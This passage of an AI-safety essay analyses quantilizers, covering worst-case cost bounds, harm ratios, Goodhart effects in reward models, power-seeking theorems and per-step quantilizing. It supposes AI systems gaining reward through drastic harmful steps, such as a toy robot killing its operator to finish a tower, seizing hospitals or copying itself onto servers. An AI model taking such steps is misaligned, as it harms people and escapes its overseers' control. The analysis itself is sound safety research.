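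This number can be enormous even if the score is perfectly accurate. Suppose the solutions to a one-in-a-million task are a million equally good plans, each with base probability 10⁻¹². A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ picks one of them at random, and its bound is a million times k. The weighted sum settles on one plan, and its bound is a trillion times k. If one action in a billion is catastrophic, the quantilizer's bound on the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand, while the weighted sum's bound is vacuous because its chosen plan could be catastrophic. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so designers can't treat the choice as random just because they don't know which plan the system will settle on.

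The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the actions. If people could word the same plan in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the system counts each wording as a separate action, then each wording scores β·ln 1,000 lower than the plan would as a single action. A quantilizer is unaffected, because the wordings have the same total probability as the plan and the same place in the ranking. The weighted sum steers the system away from individually bizarre actions, which may be useful, but it provides no guarantee about harm.

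### Cutting off the top

A quantilizer still has some chance of taking the highest-scoring actions, where an incomplete score would probably be most misleading. One possible fix is to sample only actions between, for example, the 90th and 99th percentiles. Another is to always take the action at the 99th percentile.

Fixing one action has the same problem as the weighted sum, since the adversary can put all the harm on that action. A smaller change is to skip the top fraction t and sample from the rest of the top q, which gives a probability ratio of 1/(q − t). With q = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the ratio rises from 10 to about 11. This weakens the guarantee and also excludes the actions with the highest stated utility. In the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a respondent explains that the standard quantilizer stays as close as possible to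 the base distribution, by the measure used in the proof, because that allows the highest guaranteed value. If designers instead assume that the score gets worse more quickly towards the top, cutting off the top is sometimes optimal.

Cutting the highest-scoring actions therefore requires a reason to believe that the harm is concentrated among them. Evidence for this would come from the tail of the score's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a measure backfires depends critically on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed in its tail. When that gap has a long tail, pushing the measure higher can make the true goal worse. In that case, the highest-scoring actions rank highest mostly because of error, and somewhat lower-scoring actions are better.

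If one attempt in a million succeeds and the score ranks the solutions first, skipping the top 1% of actions discards every solution. A much thinner cut can keep almost all of them. Suppose one action in a billion is catastrophic, and the designers suspect that these actions have the highest scores. They could keep q at 10⁻⁶ and skip the top 10⁻⁸. If they are right, the system still almost always finds a solution and never causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophic actions have lower scores, the cut raises the bound by only 1%.

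This precaution sacrifices little, but the cutoff is hard to place. Finding the score that marks the top 10⁻⁸ takes at least hundreds of millions of samples. We would also need evidence that the dangerous actions score above it, and almost nobody has tried those actions.

### Choosing q from the accuracy of a learned score

Jeremy Gillen proposes a more systematic way of using such evidence in the post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. He objects that Taylor's bound gives designers little help in choosing q, because they don't know the hidden cost or how much of it would be too much. But they can test their score on ordinary behavior, so they may know how accurate it is there.

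Gillen assumes that every policy has a true value between 0 and 1, and that a learned model, ϕ, gives a probability distribution for each policy's value. The designers test ϕ's predictions on examples they didn't use in training and use the results to get a *generalization bound*, an upper limit B on the model's average prediction error over policies drawn from γ. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability density that ϕ assigned to the true value, so confident mistakes count heavily.

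He then extends q to rules other than quantilizing. A policy that multiplies each base probability by some weight L and rescales has

q = (average of L under γ) ÷ (largest value of L).

For a quantilizer, L is 1 for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest, which gives the usual q. The same proof as before shows that the expected hidden cost of any such policy is at most k/q. Gillen treats the model's prediction error as the hidden cost, after adding a constant C to keep it from being negative. Under the new policy, the error plus C is then at most (B + C)/q.

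The system considers every set of true values that this limit allows and chooses the policy with the highest average value in the worst case. A more accurate model permits a smaller q, so the system can optimize harder. If the designers know only the average distance between the learned score and the true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's measure of error, the best policy sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring actions, where the model's estimates are too uncertain.

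Designers can use the method to find which q their evidence supports, but that q may be far too large for a hard task. In the simpler version, k is the average distance between the score and the true value. If a solution is worth 1 and a failure 0, a quantilizer with q = p has a guaranteed value of 1 − k/p, so at p = 10⁻⁶ the guarantee is above zero only if k is below one in a million. If the task had no solutions and one in a million attempts were wrongly scored as solutions, k would be exactly one in a million. To rule this out by testing, the designers would need about three million human attempts with known true values and no scoring errors among them.

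Current generalization bounds are much weaker than that. Gillen cites a handwritten-digit classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%, for which the theoretical bound is about 16%. If a learned score had an average error bound of 0.16, the guarantee would be vacuous for any q below 0.16. Using the actual error would lower that threshold only to 0.018, which is enough for tasks that about one person in 55 can do.

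Gillen hopes that ϕ can be useful where the score is not, because uncertainty may be much easier to learn than human values. A model could simply become less certain the further a situation is from its training data. Such a model would indicate which solutions are suspect, which is the information missing according to the s/p argument. The guarantee still depends on how far the designers can trust the model on rare plans, and testing it on ordinary behavior gives little evidence about that. Gillen acknowledges that developers will be tempted to bypass the limits his version puts on capabilities.

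Commenters on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* pressed this last point. One argued that the approach limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it, and that allowing a little more optimization would always be tempting. Each step would do little extra harm, until developers found they had already crossed a dangerous threshold. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory may be less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand. Another commenter pointed out that almost any method of restraining a policy, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. A proof that a rule is optimal is therefore of little use to designers until they know which worst case resembles their own situation.

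### An optimizer with only a few bits of output

One criticism is that a quantilizer is nothing new, because it performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or about 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶. Researchers had already considered making AI systems safe by restricting their outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers fail too.

If someone prepares a fixed list of 1/q random samples from the base distribution, an optimizer needs only log₂(1/q) bits to name an entry, and the best entry will probably lie in or near the top fraction q. A longer list makes this almost certain and needs only a few extra bits. Conversely, if a short message of n bits is enough to specify an excellent strategy, a random strategy will match it with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that will do at least as well.

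This second half works only if the base distribution resembles the output of random computer programs, in which short descriptions are common. The usual reply is that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution. If the base distribution is a household robot's random movements, nearly all of them are useless twitching, so q must be tiny to produce anything of value. If people steer the robot by joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer trained on their behavior with q = 0.25 will always succeed, because their success rate, p = 0.5, is greater than q. That quantilizer is equivalent to a human imitator plus an optimizer that uses two bits to choose among the imitator's random variations.

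An optimizer that picks one entry from a list of 2ⁿ samples is doing best-of-2ⁿ sampling, so its cost bound is 2ⁿ·k, and each additional bit doubles that bound. When each sample has a p = 10⁻⁶ chance of success, 20 bits give a 65% chance of solving the task and 22 bits give 98%, while the bound rises from about one million times k to about four million times k. The s/p limit therefore means that a hard task needs about log₂(1/p) bits of selection, whichever selection rule is used.

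The guarantee holds for those 20 bits only because every possible message selects something a person might have done. If the 20 bits directly controlled a power station, they could select settings no operator would use, and our knowledge of operators would then put no limit on the harm. Two systems that choose equally good plans might also differ internally in ways that make one more likely to exploit a hardware flaw to get around the restriction, and the equivalence in performance doesn't rule that out.

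### Targeted impact

The targeted-impact variant that MIRI mentions keeps the guarantee only for the domain the designers name. This answers the complaint that a system with little effect on the world couldn't cure a disease, since a cure is a very large effect.

Suppose a quantilizer designs drugs, and an average human attempt does 1 unit of hidden harm, with 0.001 from damage to the laboratory's computers and 0.999 from the drug. At q = 10⁻⁶, the bound on total harm is a million units. If the designers name the computers as the protected domain, the bound there is only 1,000 units, and the drug's effects on the world are unrestricted. The designers must control the remaining 999,000 units of possible harm by some other means, such as clinical trials that catch a bad drug before patients use it.

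The variant therefore assumes that its designers can specify what counts as harm in the protected domain, and that ordinary human attempts do very little of it. It also assumes that, outside the domain, either the stated utility reflects everything that matters or some other safeguard catches what it misses. For example, a guarantee that covers only a laboratory's computers does not limit the harm from a poisonous drug developed there.

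In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn doubts the targeted impact approach because Taylor's derivation ends in the same condition for it as for ordinary quantilizers. He adds that he may be missing something, but he appears to be right about the procedure. A quantilizer's choice depends on γ, U and q, not on the hidden cost, so defining the cost more narrowly can't change what the system does at a given q.

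It can let the designers accept a lower q. If one ordinary action in a trillion causes a catastrophe in the protected domain, and one in a billion causes a catastrophe of any kind, then designers who tolerate a risk of one in a thousand can set q as low as 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. The system could then reliably solve tasks at which one human attempt in a billion succeeds, but the quantilizer's own bound would be vacuous for catastrophes outside the domain.

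## If the guarantee is lost, is the outcome actually dangerous?

When the bound is vacuous, the designers can't rule out a catastrophe from what they know about the base distribution, but that doesn't make one likely. The bound k/q describes the worst case, while the real risk on a hard task depends on how often successful attempts are also harmful.

### The harm ratio

Suppose again that the score ranks every solution above every failure, and that the designers set q equal to the solution rate p. The quantilizer then picks among the solutions alone, each in proportion to how often people would produce it. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is the catastrophe rate among solutions. The *harm ratio* is that rate divided by ε, the catastrophe rate among all human attempts, so

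probability of catastrophe at q = p  =  ε × harm ratio.

If success and catastrophe are independent, the harm ratio is 1, and a quantilizer that always solves a one-in-a-million task is exactly as safe as one ordinary human attempt. If no solution is catastrophic, the ratio is 0 and the quantilizer is safer than a human attempt.

Bayes' rule gives a more useful form. The harm ratio equals the share of catastrophes that also solve the task, divided by p, which means that

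probability of catastrophe at q = p  =  (ε/p) × (share of catastrophes that also solve the task).

The first factor is the guaranteed bound at q = p, and the second is the fraction of that bound that is actually reached. For a task with p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the possibilities are as follows.

| Share of catastrophes that also solve the task | Harm ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
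| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million (no connection) | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 1 million | 10⁻³ |

The risk reaches the bound only if every catastrophe is also a solution. That seems implausible for accidents, because a laboratory fire or a leaked pathogen doesn't help cure cancer, and people who cause such accidents have usually failed at their task. It is more plausible for deliberate acts, such as seizing control of a country's hospitals and budgets, which could help with almost any large project.

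"Solution" here has to mean any action that scores as one. MIRI gives the example of a plan that lowers cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. The plan cures nobody, but if the score counts only cancer cases, the plan belongs in the share of actions that are solutions.

For a harder task, with p = 10⁻¹² and the same ε, the bound ε/p is 1,000, which is vacuous. If success and catastrophe are independent, the risk is still one in a billion. If one catastrophe in a million also solves the task, the risk is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a thousand. If one catastrophe in a thousand does, every solution is a catastrophe. As solutions get rarer, a smaller overlap between catastrophes and solutions is enough to make the quantilizer dangerous.

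Designers can sometimes estimate the catastrophe rate among solutions directly, without knowing ε or p. If none of 300 past solutions to comparable problems caused a catastrophe, then by the rule of three the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million past solutions, and the tasks that most need a tiny q have few or no past solutions. The past solutions would also have to resemble what the quantilizer samples. In the laboratories that produced them, colleagues, regulators and budgets stopped many bad ideas early, while the quantilizer might draw from everything a person could have proposed.

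### Competence as a common cause

One reason to expect a harm ratio above 1 is that success and catastrophe may both require skill. Marklund and colleagues, who attribute catastrophe to extraordinary competence, describe a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, and it needs training before it can do anything more, good or bad. Their coding agent for an energy grid would similarly need considerable skill to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

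If very capable people make one attempt in a thousand, and all solutions and all catastrophes come from those attempts, then the harm ratio is at least 1,000 when solutions and catastrophes are otherwise unrelated. In general, if both outcomes require a trait that a fraction t of attempts have, the ratio is 1/t. With a ratio of 1,000, p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the risk is one in a million, which is a thousand times higher than for an ordinary attempt and a thousand times lower than the bound. With a shared cause of this kind, the risk equals that of one attempt by a highly capable person, which people already accept every day.

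The competence argument also suggests that holding an agent back could be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Their baseline is the set of best policies an agent could choose with no information about its environment or its designers' wishes. The agent then pursues an imperfect score, with a penalty for moving away from those policies. They prove that for any amount of information about the designers' wishes, however small, some score carrying that much information does better than the baseline when the agent pursues it with some limited strength. The proof needs only a chance that some of the baseline policies are in fact better than others.

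This result supports the idea behind quantilizing, but it is weak for hard tasks. It shows that a useful setting exists but not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny. The baseline in the theorem is uninformed behavior, such as that of the fallen robot, while a quantilizer starts from what people would do. The proof doesn't imply that the strength needed to cure a disease is within the safe range. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting capabilities also limits the value a system can produce, and they suggest that designers instead keep updating the score while the agent works.

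### Where the score and the true goal part ways

The harm ratio also depends on which high-scoring actions are harmful. Quantilizers are suited to cases where most actions are harmless and mediocre, a small fraction are harmless and good, and a much smaller fraction score highest but are disastrous. Suppose the good actions have a total probability of 10⁻⁶ and the disastrous ones 10⁻⁹. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is safe but almost always useless. With q = 10⁻⁶, it always meets the requirement and causes a disaster one time in a thousand. With q = 10⁻⁹, it always causes a disaster. Here, choosing q far below p greatly increases the risk of disaster without making success more likely.

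In a worse case, the only way to score well is to do harm. Optimizing more gently can't make a high-scoring system safe, so the designers need to fix the score.

One proposed variant would choose at random among the actions whose scores come within some percentage of the highest possible score. It would rarely choose mediocre actions, but it would be more likely to choose one in the disastrous band, and nothing limits how much it can raise an action's probability. Its proposer suggested pairing it with a score that has a low ceiling and a workplace where a safe solution is easy to reach. For example, a system whose score stops rising after one paperclip could have wire, simple tools and a pair of robot arms within reach. If one safe plan exists, many similar ones probably do too, and they would outnumber the strange ones.

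The suggestion amounts to raising the solution rate by adding harmless solutions, which lowers both the harm ratio and the bound. Designers can do this when they know roughly how to solve the task themselves. If they knew which tools would make a cure for cancer easy to find, solutions to that task would no longer be rare under human behavior.

### Harmful acts that make success easier

The chance that a successful plan contains a harmful act can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the act is almost unimaginably rare. A toy model makes the mechanism clear. A robot has to build a tower by placing one brick on each of N steps, with a human operator nearby. On each step, its base distribution gives these probabilities:

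- 1/4 to placing a normal brick;
- 1/4 to placing a wobbly brick;
- 10⁻²⁰ to pressing a button that kills the operator, while also placing a normal brick;
- the remainder, almost exactly 1/2, to doing nothing.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ represents very thorough safety training. Capability training then makes the robot always finish the tower. In the model, the robot does this by picking at random among the successful sequences, as a quantilizer with q = p would.

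In the first version, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones. An ordinary step supplies a usable brick half the time, and the button always supplies one, so a successful tower of any realistic height is about twice as likely to involve a killing as an unselected run of the same length (a harm ratio of 2). The probability that a finished tower of N bricks involved a killing is about 2N × 10⁻²⁰, which doesn't reach one half until N is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

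In the second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. A robot that leaves the operator alone must place N normal bricks, with probability (1/4)ᴺ. After killing the operator, it can use either kind, so each remaining step succeeds with probability 1/2. Adding up the possible moments for the killing gives

odds of a killing in a finished tower ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × (2ᴺ − 1).

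Each extra brick doubles the odds. The table compares the two versions. The bound is the ε/p limit for the clumsy operator, where ε is the chance that an unselected run of N steps includes a killing.

| Bricks (N) | Bound, clumsy operator | Actual risk, wobbly bricks allowed | Actual risk, clumsy operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 30 | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
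| 40 | vacuous | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | vacuous | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 60 | vacuous | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.4% |
| 65 | vacuous | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60% |
| 75 | vacuous | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 99.9% |

The bound becomes vacuous at 31 bricks, but the risk stays below one in a million for more than a dozen bricks after that. In this version, the outcome does become dangerous as the tower gets taller. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to push the probability of pressing the button down to around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. No training method based on a learned model of people's preferences could plausibly be that reliable.

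The killing supplies only one brick in the first version, but in the second it removes a restriction on every later step, so its advantage compounds. A real harmful act of the second kind might be an AI system copying itself onto 1,000 servers, since the copies expand what it can do for as long as they run.

The result holds under some changes to the game. If the robot can press the button only on the first step, the odds halve, which delays the danger by one brick. If each wobbly brick makes the clumsy operator knock over the tower only one time in ten, the odds still grow exponentially but with a smaller base, so the killing becomes more likely than not at about 826 bricks instead of 65.

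The model is unfair to quantilizers in one respect, because its robot places bricks at random, while people plan ahead to avoid wobbly ones. The robot becomes dangerous when honest success becomes rarer than the harmful act that would replace it. If the base distribution places a normal brick 90% of the time and a wobbly one otherwise, and the operator is fully clumsy, this happens at about 415 bricks. By then the chance of building the tower honestly has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁹, which is also the chance that the robot kills the operator before it has placed any wobbly brick.

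The same comparison applies to many other tasks. Let d be the probability that a person solves a task honestly, and g the probability that a person takes some drastic step that would solve nearly any task. The drastic step's share of solutions is g/(d + g). If g is 10⁻⁹, a quantilizer that reliably solves a task with d = 10⁻⁶ takes the drastic step about one time in a thousand. At d = 10⁻⁹ it does so half the time, and at d = 10⁻¹² it does so 99.9% of the time. Because g is the same for every task, the drastic step's share grows as tasks get harder, even if people never become more reckless.

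### Theorems about power-seeking

One argument that such all-purpose drastic steps exist is based on instrumental convergence. Researchers call a goal instrumentally convergent when a wide variety of agents would find it useful and so pursue it. Thorstad describes power in these terms in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Several theorems try to make this idea precise, and one of them covers quantilizers.

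Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the video game Pac-Man to illustrate why maximizers tend to seek power. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and later choose between an apple and a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit has the highest utility in four of them, so a maximizer stays alive in those four. Staying alive is a simple form of power because it keeps more options open.

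Turner and Tadepalli prove that the pattern depends on retargetability rather than maximizing. A procedure is retargetable if its designers can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing its utility function. Suppose that one set of options contains n copies of another. Then for every utility function, at least n times as many reassignments of its values among the outcomes lead the procedure to favor the larger set as lead it to favor the smaller one. The theorem covers quantilizers with any q, satisficers, and agents that choose the best of several random draws.

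Power can lead to an enormous number of outcomes, so n can be enormous too. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 and three equally likely outcomes picks the best one and survives in the same four cases out of six.

The proof assumes, however, that the base distribution gives every option the same probability. If a thousand plans involve seizing power and one doesn't, the probability of seizing power under that distribution is already 1,000/1,001. A quantilizer built on it has the same problem at every q, including q = 1. Human behavior is far from uniform. The total probability that people choose any of the power-seizing plans might be one in a billion, and a quantilizer based on human behavior then can't raise it above 10⁻⁹/q.

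A related theorem in the paper covers any procedure that chooses using only the expected utilities of the available options. That theorem doesn't apply to a quantilizer with a human base distribution either, because its choice also depends on how likely people are to take each action. The base distribution can contain information about acceptable methods that the score leaves out. Some of this protection remains even when q is tiny, because the quantilizer still weights each solution by its probability under human behavior. The protection fails when the honest solutions have less total probability than the power-seizing ones, which is the same comparison between d and g.

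The theorem has two other limits when applied to real systems. It counts all reassignments of a utility function equally, but designers don't choose their scores by shuffling values at random. It also requires the larger set to contain exact copies of the smaller one, so having more options isn't always enough. Suppose going left leads to one certain outcome, and going right offers two gambles over the other two outcomes, at 30/70 or 70/30. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer goes left in four of the six assignments, although the right has more options.

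Turner and Tadepalli write in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The results don't apply to a system that designers can't retarget, and they are less worrying for one that designers can retarget only over its immediate actions. In an online post about the paper, one of its authors worries that publicizing it might reinforce subtly misguided accounts of utility maximization. A commenter was impressed by the theorem but unsure what a tendency across reassigned utility functions implies for any one agent. For quantilizers, the theorem gives a reason to expect that power would help with most tasks, which raises the share of power-seizing catastrophes that are also solutions. It gives no estimate of how likely people are to seize power.

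### Solving the task by building a maximizer

A drastic step doesn't have to look violent. A person with a very hard problem might write a powerful optimizing program, give it the same incomplete score, and let it run. A quantilizer that imitated this person would be only as safe as the program it built, which would have no safety properties.

Taylor replies that people would almost never build a maximizer, so the 1/q cap keeps the quantilizer unlikely to build one. This is convincing if, for example, the probability that a person would build a working maximizer is 10⁻¹². At q = 0.01, the quantilizer would then build one with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion runs.

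At q = 10⁻⁶, the limit is one in a million, which many designers would still accept, but at q = 10⁻¹² there is no limit. A working maximizer would also solve almost any task, so it belongs in the comparison between d and g. It accounts for about one solution in a million if people solve the task directly one time in a million, but 99.9% of solutions if they solve it directly one time in 10¹⁵. The reply therefore holds at small q as long as direct solutions remain more common than successful attempts to build a maximizer.

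Choosing a better base distribution for the task can weaken the reply. A group of expert programmers is more likely than the general public to solve a programming problem, and also more likely to build a dangerous program. The base distribution also changes over time, since people become more likely to hand hard problems to AI systems as those systems improve. An estimate of 10⁻¹² that was reasonable when few people could do this may later be far too low.

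Some researchers believe that any plan able to solve the hardest tasks must contain something like a maximizer. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) describe research on the scale of curing cancer as having a very large search space, in which only a relatively tiny set of action sequences succeeds. Designers can specify the outcome but not the steps, and the obstacles are varied and impossible to predict. They argue that an AI system able to get past all of these obstacles will be well described as choosing actions to reach an outcome. They also argue that training by behavior specifies goals very imprecisely, so this outcome is unlikely to be the one its designers wanted.

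If they are right, nearly every solution to such a task comes from a goal-directed process. That alone doesn't make the harm ratio high, because the process could be a person. Their examples of comparable work include the Apollo program, the Human Genome Project and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Determined people with clear goals completed all of these, and none was a catastrophe. They also list the Manhattan Project, which is less comforting because the solution was itself a weapon.

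The disagreement is then about what kind of goal-directed process the base distribution contains. If a quantilizer samples from what a careful research institute would do, its actions come from people who want the cure and also want to avoid hurting anybody. Barnett and Gillen worry about systems that developers train on outcomes, which may acquire the aim of finding a cure without the aim of avoiding harm. They are fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but they think their report likely contains mistakes, and that such a mistake could plausibly change the conclusions dramatically.

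### Whether a reliable judge removes the problem

The harm ratio can be low because solutions happen to be harmless or because the score reliably marks harmful plans down. Some researchers are optimistic about the score. They think it matters little whether good plans make up 1% of all plans or 0.00000001%, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad can combine that judgment with an optimizer to find the good ones. Picking out one plan in 100 takes about 7 bits of selection, and one in ten billion takes about 33. Developers who can manage 7 bits have no obvious reason to get stuck before 33.

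The skeptics reply that judging plans takes too long. If thinking through the consequences of one plan takes ten hours, finding a single good plan among ten billion by sampling would take the judges 100 billion hours, or about 11 million years of continuous work. Until they found one, the system would see only failures and have nothing to learn from.

The optimists answer that a judge can do more than pass or fail a plan. When researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, people compared pairs of attempts and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, so the robot could improve long before it succeeded. Judges can also point to the part of a plan that goes wrong, and a capable model can learn to predict their verdicts. The skeptics accept that this helps, but they point out that for many problems, such as reversing cryptographic hash functions, finding a solution is still much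 harder than checking one. A Go program that wins one game in 100,000 against an expert may also be losing for structural reasons that more selection cannot fix.

Even when selection can find rare solutions, its safety depends on the judge's mistakes. Suppose, pessimistically, that every plan that isn't good is harmful, and that the judge approves every good plan and one harmful plan in a million. If 1% of plans are good (about 7 bits of selection), about 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one. If one plan in ten billion is good (about 33 bits), about 10,000 harmful plans pass for every good one. To keep the harmful share of approved plans near 1% on the harder task, the judge could approve only one harmful plan in a trillion.

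Two judges that each pass one harmful plan in a million would together pass one in a trillion if their errors were independent. In practice, a plan that fools one judge is likely to fool another that reasons the same way. If the second judge catches only half of the first one's mistakes, together they pass one harmful plan in two million, and about 5,000 harmful plans still pass for each good one.

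The case for danger depends heavily on the pessimistic assumption. Most failed attempts to cure cancer are harmless and unconvincing, so the judge needs to worry only about fakes, meaning harmful plans that look like cures. If fakes are 1,000 times rarer than real cures, a judge who approved all of both would approve only one fake for every 1,000 cures. The optimists are therefore right that rarity alone doesn't make the outcome unsafe. But a judge tested on common plans may still fail on rare ones, as their critics point out. People who believe that powerful plans are usually harmful will expect many more fakes than people who believe that most plans just fail.

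### What experiments have measured

Carey provided some early direct evidence in 2019, when he published three tests on simulated games, including the Hopper test. In each, he gave the system a score that differed from the real aim and trained a neural network to copy the human runs in the top q by that score. He compared this network with one that copied all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

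| Game | Human runs | Score given to the system | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far forward the robot leans | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points |

Carey treated the bumper trick as cheating and subtracted a penalty for it from the true performance. In all three games, the maximizers got high scores but performed badly by the real aim, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

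Of the three games, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because its hidden effect can only be harmful. Carey expected quantilizers to do best there, but they did best in Hopper. In the human runs of Hopper, leaning forward went together with moving well, so the runs with the highest scores also did well on the real aim. Hopper therefore had a low harm ratio, which affected the results more than whether the guarantee applied.

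The tests can't show what happens when solutions are rare. The smallest q was 0.01, which leaves about 9 runs in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, even fewer than in Hopper. Four runs are very few for training a network to play a game, and Carey names learning from a limited sample and imperfect copying as sources of error that could undermine the guarantees. He trained each system only five times, and the worst outcome in any game was a low score.

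*Catastrophic Goodhart* cites a study of much stronger selection, in which Gao and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model (a learned score). True performance began to fall once training had moved the language model too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The score had been a useful guide until then, which fits the idea that it agrees with the real aim over ordinary behavior and diverges from it further out. The study also shows that the harm from over-optimizing is measurable well before any dramatic failure.

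How fast scores and true value stop agreeing as selection gets stricter depends on how common very large errors are in the reward model. Suppose that a response's true value and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The top 1% of responses by score are then about 1.9 standard deviations better than average in true value, and the top millionth are about 3.5 better, so stricter selection keeps finding better responses. Now suppose that the score is exact for most responses, but one response in 10,000 has an error spread evenly between zero and 10,000 standard deviations. The top millionth by score are then the responses with the largest errors, and their true value is about average.

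*Catastrophic Goodhart* measured the error tails of open-source reward models to find out which case is closer to reality. Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study adapted an existing method of searching for inputs that make models misbehave. The results were consistent with light tails, as in the bell-curve example. This is moderately good news for quantilizing with a small q, because it suggests that very high scores don't come mostly from huge errors.

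The measurements cover how well a response does by the reward model's standard, and a catastrophic response could be too rare to show up in them. Suppose one response in a billion were disastrous and scored slightly above the genuine solutions to a task whose solutions are one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ would still choose the disastrous response one time in a thousand. A small error could be enough to put such responses at the top of the ranking, and a reward model with light-tailed errors can still make a small error about a disastrous response.

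## Does splitting a hard task into ordinary steps help?

Splitting a hard task into ordinary steps helps a quantilizer only if its score can distinguish good steps from bad ones. If it can, the quantilizer can choose its plan one step at a time with a much larger q, and could reach a result nobody would hit in one attempt while every step stays within the ordinary range. For example, a random guess opens a safe with six ten-digit dials one time in a million. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a quantilizer that counts clicks and uses q = 0.1 for each dial opens the safe every time. If nothing changes until all six digits are right, no score can identify a good first digit, and the quantilizer again needs q = 10⁻⁶ for the whole combination.

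Even when the designers can score individual steps, they still have to work out what the steps do together.

### Why the factors multiply

The probability that a person follows a particular course of action is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. A quantilizer can raise each of those probabilities by a factor of 1/q. The world's responses between steps have the same probabilities whoever is acting, so they cancel, and after T steps

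probability ratio ≤ (1/q)ᵀ.

For the six dials, the ratio is 10⁶, the same ratio that any reliable solver of a one-in-a-million task must have. For 100 choices, each from the top 1%, it is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. If the designers know only the average hidden cost of a complete human attempt, their cost bound is 10²⁰⁰ times that average.

A course of action made of top-1% steps is therefore very different from a top-1% course of action. Suppose a project consists of 100 independent decisions, and the quality of each follows a bell curve. A project in the top 1% overall is on average about 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one. A project in which every decision comes from the top 1% is about 27 standard deviations better, and people would produce one at least that good with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁶.

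A commenter in the discussion about cutting off the top of the distribution drew the same conclusion. A policy whose every action is at the 99th percentile of human behavior quickly leaves that distribution, so the usual guarantee no longer covers it. The commenter thought that this might not be all bad, because moderation at each step might have other benefits that nobody understands yet. The commenter gave no proof of this, but one is available for some kinds of harm.

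### When the costs add instead

Suppose the hidden harm of a run is the sum of the hidden harms of its steps. The *state* is everything that has happened so far. The designers need to make the strong assumption that, from every state the system can reach at step i, one step of ordinary human behavior has an expected hidden harm of at most kᵢ.

The quantilizer raises the probability of each action in that state by at most 1/qᵢ, so its expected cost for the step is at most kᵢ/qᵢ. This holds in every reachable state, so it also holds on average, however strange the mixture of states the earlier steps have produced. Adding up the steps gives

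expected total hidden cost ≤ k₁/q₁ + k₂/q₂ + … + k_T/q_T.

The table compares this sum with the bound for choosing the whole plan at once. Each step has an expected cost of 1 under human behavior, and people get each step right one time in ten.

| Steps | Expected cost of a human attempt | Bound if each step has q = 0.1 | Bound for one choice of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
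| 3 | 3 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | 6 million |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 billion |

With six steps, the per-step bounds add up to 60 times the cost of one step, while the joint bound is a million times the cost of all six. Smaller steps lower the bound further. A task made of twenty decisions that half of all people would get right also has odds of about one in a million, but choosing each with q = 0.5 at most doubles the hidden cost of a human attempt.

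Splitting the task makes the tower-building robot with the clumsy operator much safer. When it picked among whole successful sequences, a killing became more likely than not at 65 bricks. If it instead chooses each brick separately with q = 1/4, using a score that is higher for any action that places a normal brick than for any other action, it always finishes the tower. Even if the score ranks pressing the button highest, the chance of pressing it is at most 4 × 10⁻²⁰ on each step, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ over 1,000 bricks.

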